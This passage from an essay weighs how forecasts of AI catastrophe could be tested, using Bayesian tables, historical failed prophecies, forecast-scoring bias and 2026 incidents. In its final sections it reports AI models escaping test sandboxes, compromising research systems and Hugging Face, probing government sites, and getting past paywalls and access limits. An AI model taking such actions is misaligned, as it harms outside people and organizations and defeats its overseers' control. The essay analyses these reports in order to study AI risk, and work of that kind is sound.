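After a quiet decade, people with other starting beliefs would agree that the worst forecast was wrong but still disagree about why. Take a pessimist who starts at 5% that AI is safe by default, 15% that safety work suffices and 80% that it doesn't, and who thinks a quiet decade has only a 1% chance if it doesn't. After a quiet decade, this person would be 70% confident that safety work sufficed and only 26% confident that AI was safe by default. A skeptic who started at 90%, 8% and 2% and accepted the chances in the table would end up 92% confident that AI was safe by default.

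Smaller disasters would be more informative. Suppose we divide the outcomes without a major catastrophe into those with no serious harm and those with limited harm, such as an AI system killing 300 people against its developer's intentions.

| Hypothesis | No serious harm | Limited harm | Catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe by default | 80% | 20% | 0% |
| Safety work mostly suffices | 50% | 40% | 10% |
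| Safety work doesn't suffice | 5% | 15% | 80% |

With the same starting probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, a decade with no serious harm raises "safe by default" to 71%. A decade with limited harm lowers it to 40% and raises "safety work mostly suffices" to 48%. Both decades count as uneventful under the definition above, but they favor different camps. Recording only "no catastrophe" would lose this information.

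### The world wars that didn't happen

Skeptics can also appeal to history. Mueller recalls that after armies used poison gas on a large scale in the First World War, a British prime minister declared that the next war would wipe out European civilization. After the Second World War, the American ambassador Joseph Grew called a war with the Soviet Union "as certain as anything in this world", and the historian Arnold Toynbee thought wars were still growing in intensity. *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, makes the same argument, calling alarm about AI the latest in a series of panics that all proved wrong, including the New Republic's 1964 announcement of an age of famine.

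One reply is that the nuclear danger was real, but deterrence kept the peace because each side expected the other to retaliate. Poison gas may be an even better example. Several governments had large stocks of it in the Second World War and feared that their enemies would respond in kind, and as Mueller notes, armies almost never used it. Mueller also quotes a New York Times editorial with approval: "Human society can restrain a dangerous innovation once it decides to." That is a reason to think responses work, not that the dangers were imaginary.

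The reply also has weaknesses. We would expect a long peace even if neither superpower ever wanted another world war, so we can't tell from the peace alone which explanation is right. If deterrence did work, much of the credit belongs to the weapons and not to the people who gave the warnings. Hans Morgenthau has little claim to it, since he wrote in 1979 that he did not believe anything could prevent a nuclear war. Deterrence is also a poor guide to misaligned AI. It works on governments that have something to lose, and nobody knows what threat would restrain a superintelligent system.

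### Nobody would be left to score the forecast

Forecasts of extinction from AI can be graded only if humanity survives, and in that case the lowest forecast always scores best. This biases the scoring against people who now give a 10% chance of extinction, although Mueller jokes that if humanity is still here in ten years, they will be free to say they were "90 percent right".

The Brier score, which averages the squared gap between forecast and outcome, shows how this spoils the incentive to be honest. If a forecaster believes that extinction has probability q and reports p, the penalty they can expect anyone to record is:

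(1 − q) × p²

The full formula would also include q × (1 − p)², the penalty for reporting p when extinction happens. Without that term, the best report is zero, however large q is. Someone who believes the risk is 30% expects a recorded penalty of 0.063 for reporting 30% and none for reporting zero. A perfect record of predicting that humanity will survive is therefore no evidence of skill.

Lists of failed prophecies have the same bias. Anyone who compiles past predictions of human extinction will find that every one failed, even if some were sensible. But this bias doesn't explain most of the failed predictions that Mueller and CSIS cite, because a famine would have left plenty of people to record it, and a third world war very probably would have too. Those failures are fair evidence that prominent people exaggerate dangers, but only weak evidence about AI.

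Our own survival can count as evidence even though nobody could observe the alternative. In a well-known philosophical example, a prisoner who survives a firing squad of expert marksmen can reasonably suspect that they meant to miss, although he could never have noticed being dead. Similarly, in the calculation above, safety work was insufficient in only 40 of the 810 quiet worlds out of 1,000, so people in a quiet world have good reason to think theirs isn't one of the 40.

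### Evidence that could separate skeptics from safety researchers

A quiet decade is almost equally likely whether AI was safe by default or safety work made it safe, so deciding between these explanations requires other evidence.

| Evidence | If AI is safe by default | If safety work made it safe |
|---|---|---|
| Models trained without a safety measure | They behave about as well as the others | They become more dangerous as they become more capable |
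| Less careful developers | Their models cause serious incidents no more often | Their models cause more of them |
| Faults caught before release | Ordinary testing would have caught them, or they would have done little harm | Only specialized safety research caught them, and they would have done serious harm |

The most direct test is to train a model without one safety measure and compare it with a normal one. Suppose the model without the measure has an 80% chance of seriously misbehaving if AI is dangerous and a 10% chance if AI is safe by default. If it misbehaved, someone who held the beliefs in the first table after a quiet decade would lower "safe by default" from 62% to 17% and raise "safety work mostly suffices" from 33% to 72%, which would separate the two hypotheses far more than ten years of waiting.

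The most capable model is the most informative one to test, but it is also the most dangerous if the warnings are right. Researchers can start with smaller models in sealed environments and see whether the effect grows with ability. Yudkowsky and Soares would not accept a reassuring result from such models, because they suspect that AI systems may do nothing unmistakably alarming while they are too weak to be a threat. This may be true, but it also means that no safe experiment could count much against their view.

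Comparing developers is safer but easy to get wrong, because a company that looks harder for incidents finds more of them. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) noted that every major AI lab had reported recent cyber incidents, but the effort behind such reports varies enormously. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts of its models' work and found three cases in which Claude had broken into real computer systems. It later found a fourth case among transcripts the search had missed. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), it then scanned about 481 million transcripts, examined 9.2 million of them more closely, and found nothing else as serious. A company that never searched would have reported no incidents and looked safer than Anthropic. Independent testers could avoid this bias by giving every developer's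 models the same tasks, but they would still have to account for careless developers copying the methods of careful ones.

Faults caught before release are weaker evidence because, as with the Y2K tests, finding a fault proves that it existed but not that it would have caused a disaster. Narayanan and Kapoor already expect companies to find and fix bad behavior as part of making a product that works, so a fault caught by routine testing fits the skeptics' account. It would support the safety researchers if a model passed every routine test and only specialized alignment research revealed that it was deceiving its developers. Marcus says that none of the safety work sponsored by people who fear extinction has led to a demonstrated solution to the core problem. If that is still true when advanced AI arrives and the decade is quiet, it will be hard to give that work much of the credit.

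### The incidents of 2026

Several incidents in 2026 show how the camps might argue. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of an isolated environment during hacking tests and compromised parts of OpenAI's research systems and of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI said in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* that the models were running with reduced safeguards and that nobody had told them to target Hugging Face.

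Anthropic's four cases also happened during hacking tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the real internet. The UK AI Security Institute had a similar problem in a test where it deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access and asked it to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the test and affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

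OpenAI responded by pausing some of its work for two weeks. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes the company's new precautions to the Hugging Face attack and to early signs that its next model, Astra, might reach OpenAI's "Critical" level of hacking ability. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), the company added an automatic system that alerts staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they must pause the run.

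On 20 September, an OpenAI agent that was supposed to be using a stored copy of the web found a gap in the network filters and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI's safety case had assumed that the model couldn't access the live internet (IANS, *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models*, 2026). The company stopped that training run, then paused training and evaluation of all its most capable models until 1 October. It announced the pause hours after disclosing that its agents had gone beyond their instructions on federal websites (Condon, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, 2026).

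Safety researchers can describe these as faults that people caught and fixed before anything terrible happened. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes Anthropic's own cases and the British one to poor operational security and two alignment problems: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. But the missing safeguards were mainly ones that stop users from getting help with hacking. The models had still been through Anthropic's usual alignment training, which didn't prevent the unsanctioned actions. The cases therefore show a weakness in current safety work as well as a need for it.

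Narayanan and Kapoor's account also fits quite well. Like the owners of the robot that stole paperclips, OpenAI stopped and made changes, and the damage was small. However, Narayanan and Kapoor assume that developers will discover bad behavior where it can't do much harm. Here the tests themselves caused the harm, because the models could reach real systems. The same mistake with a much more capable model could do far more harm.

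Yudkowsky and Soares would probably see more warnings of the kind they had already described, followed by the usual retraining. Their forecast of the public reaction was less accurate. They wrote in 2025 that when AI systems tried a little harder to escape, "it won't be news", but the Hugging Face attack was major news, OpenAI halted work twice, and the heads of both OpenAI and Anthropic called for a slowdown. But Axios observed in August that neither company was stopping, and OpenAI resumed training within two weeks of the September incident.

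The incidents are evidence against the strongest version of "safe by default", in which AI systems never do serious unauthorized things unless someone wants them to. They are much weaker evidence about whether a catastrophe would follow without safety work. Researchers could learn more from the British test by repeating the 43 runs on a sealed copy of the internet, using versions of the model with more and less alignment training. Switching the hacking safeguards back on wouldn't help much, because the model might refuse the whole task.

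Milder incidents are common enough to track over time. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website, got around limits on data that required a fee or an access token, and used a software flaw to run commands on a server. Anthropic judged that these had "minimal real-world impact". If independent testers measured the rate of such incidents for each new model on the same tasks, skeptics and safety researchers could make competing predictions now. Skeptics should expect the rate to fall as models improve, even at developers that spend little on safety, while safety researchers should expect it to fall mainly at developers that spend a lot. Yudkowsky and Soares expect retraining to make bad behavior rarer, so they could accept a falling rate, but they should expect the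 remaining cases to become more serious.
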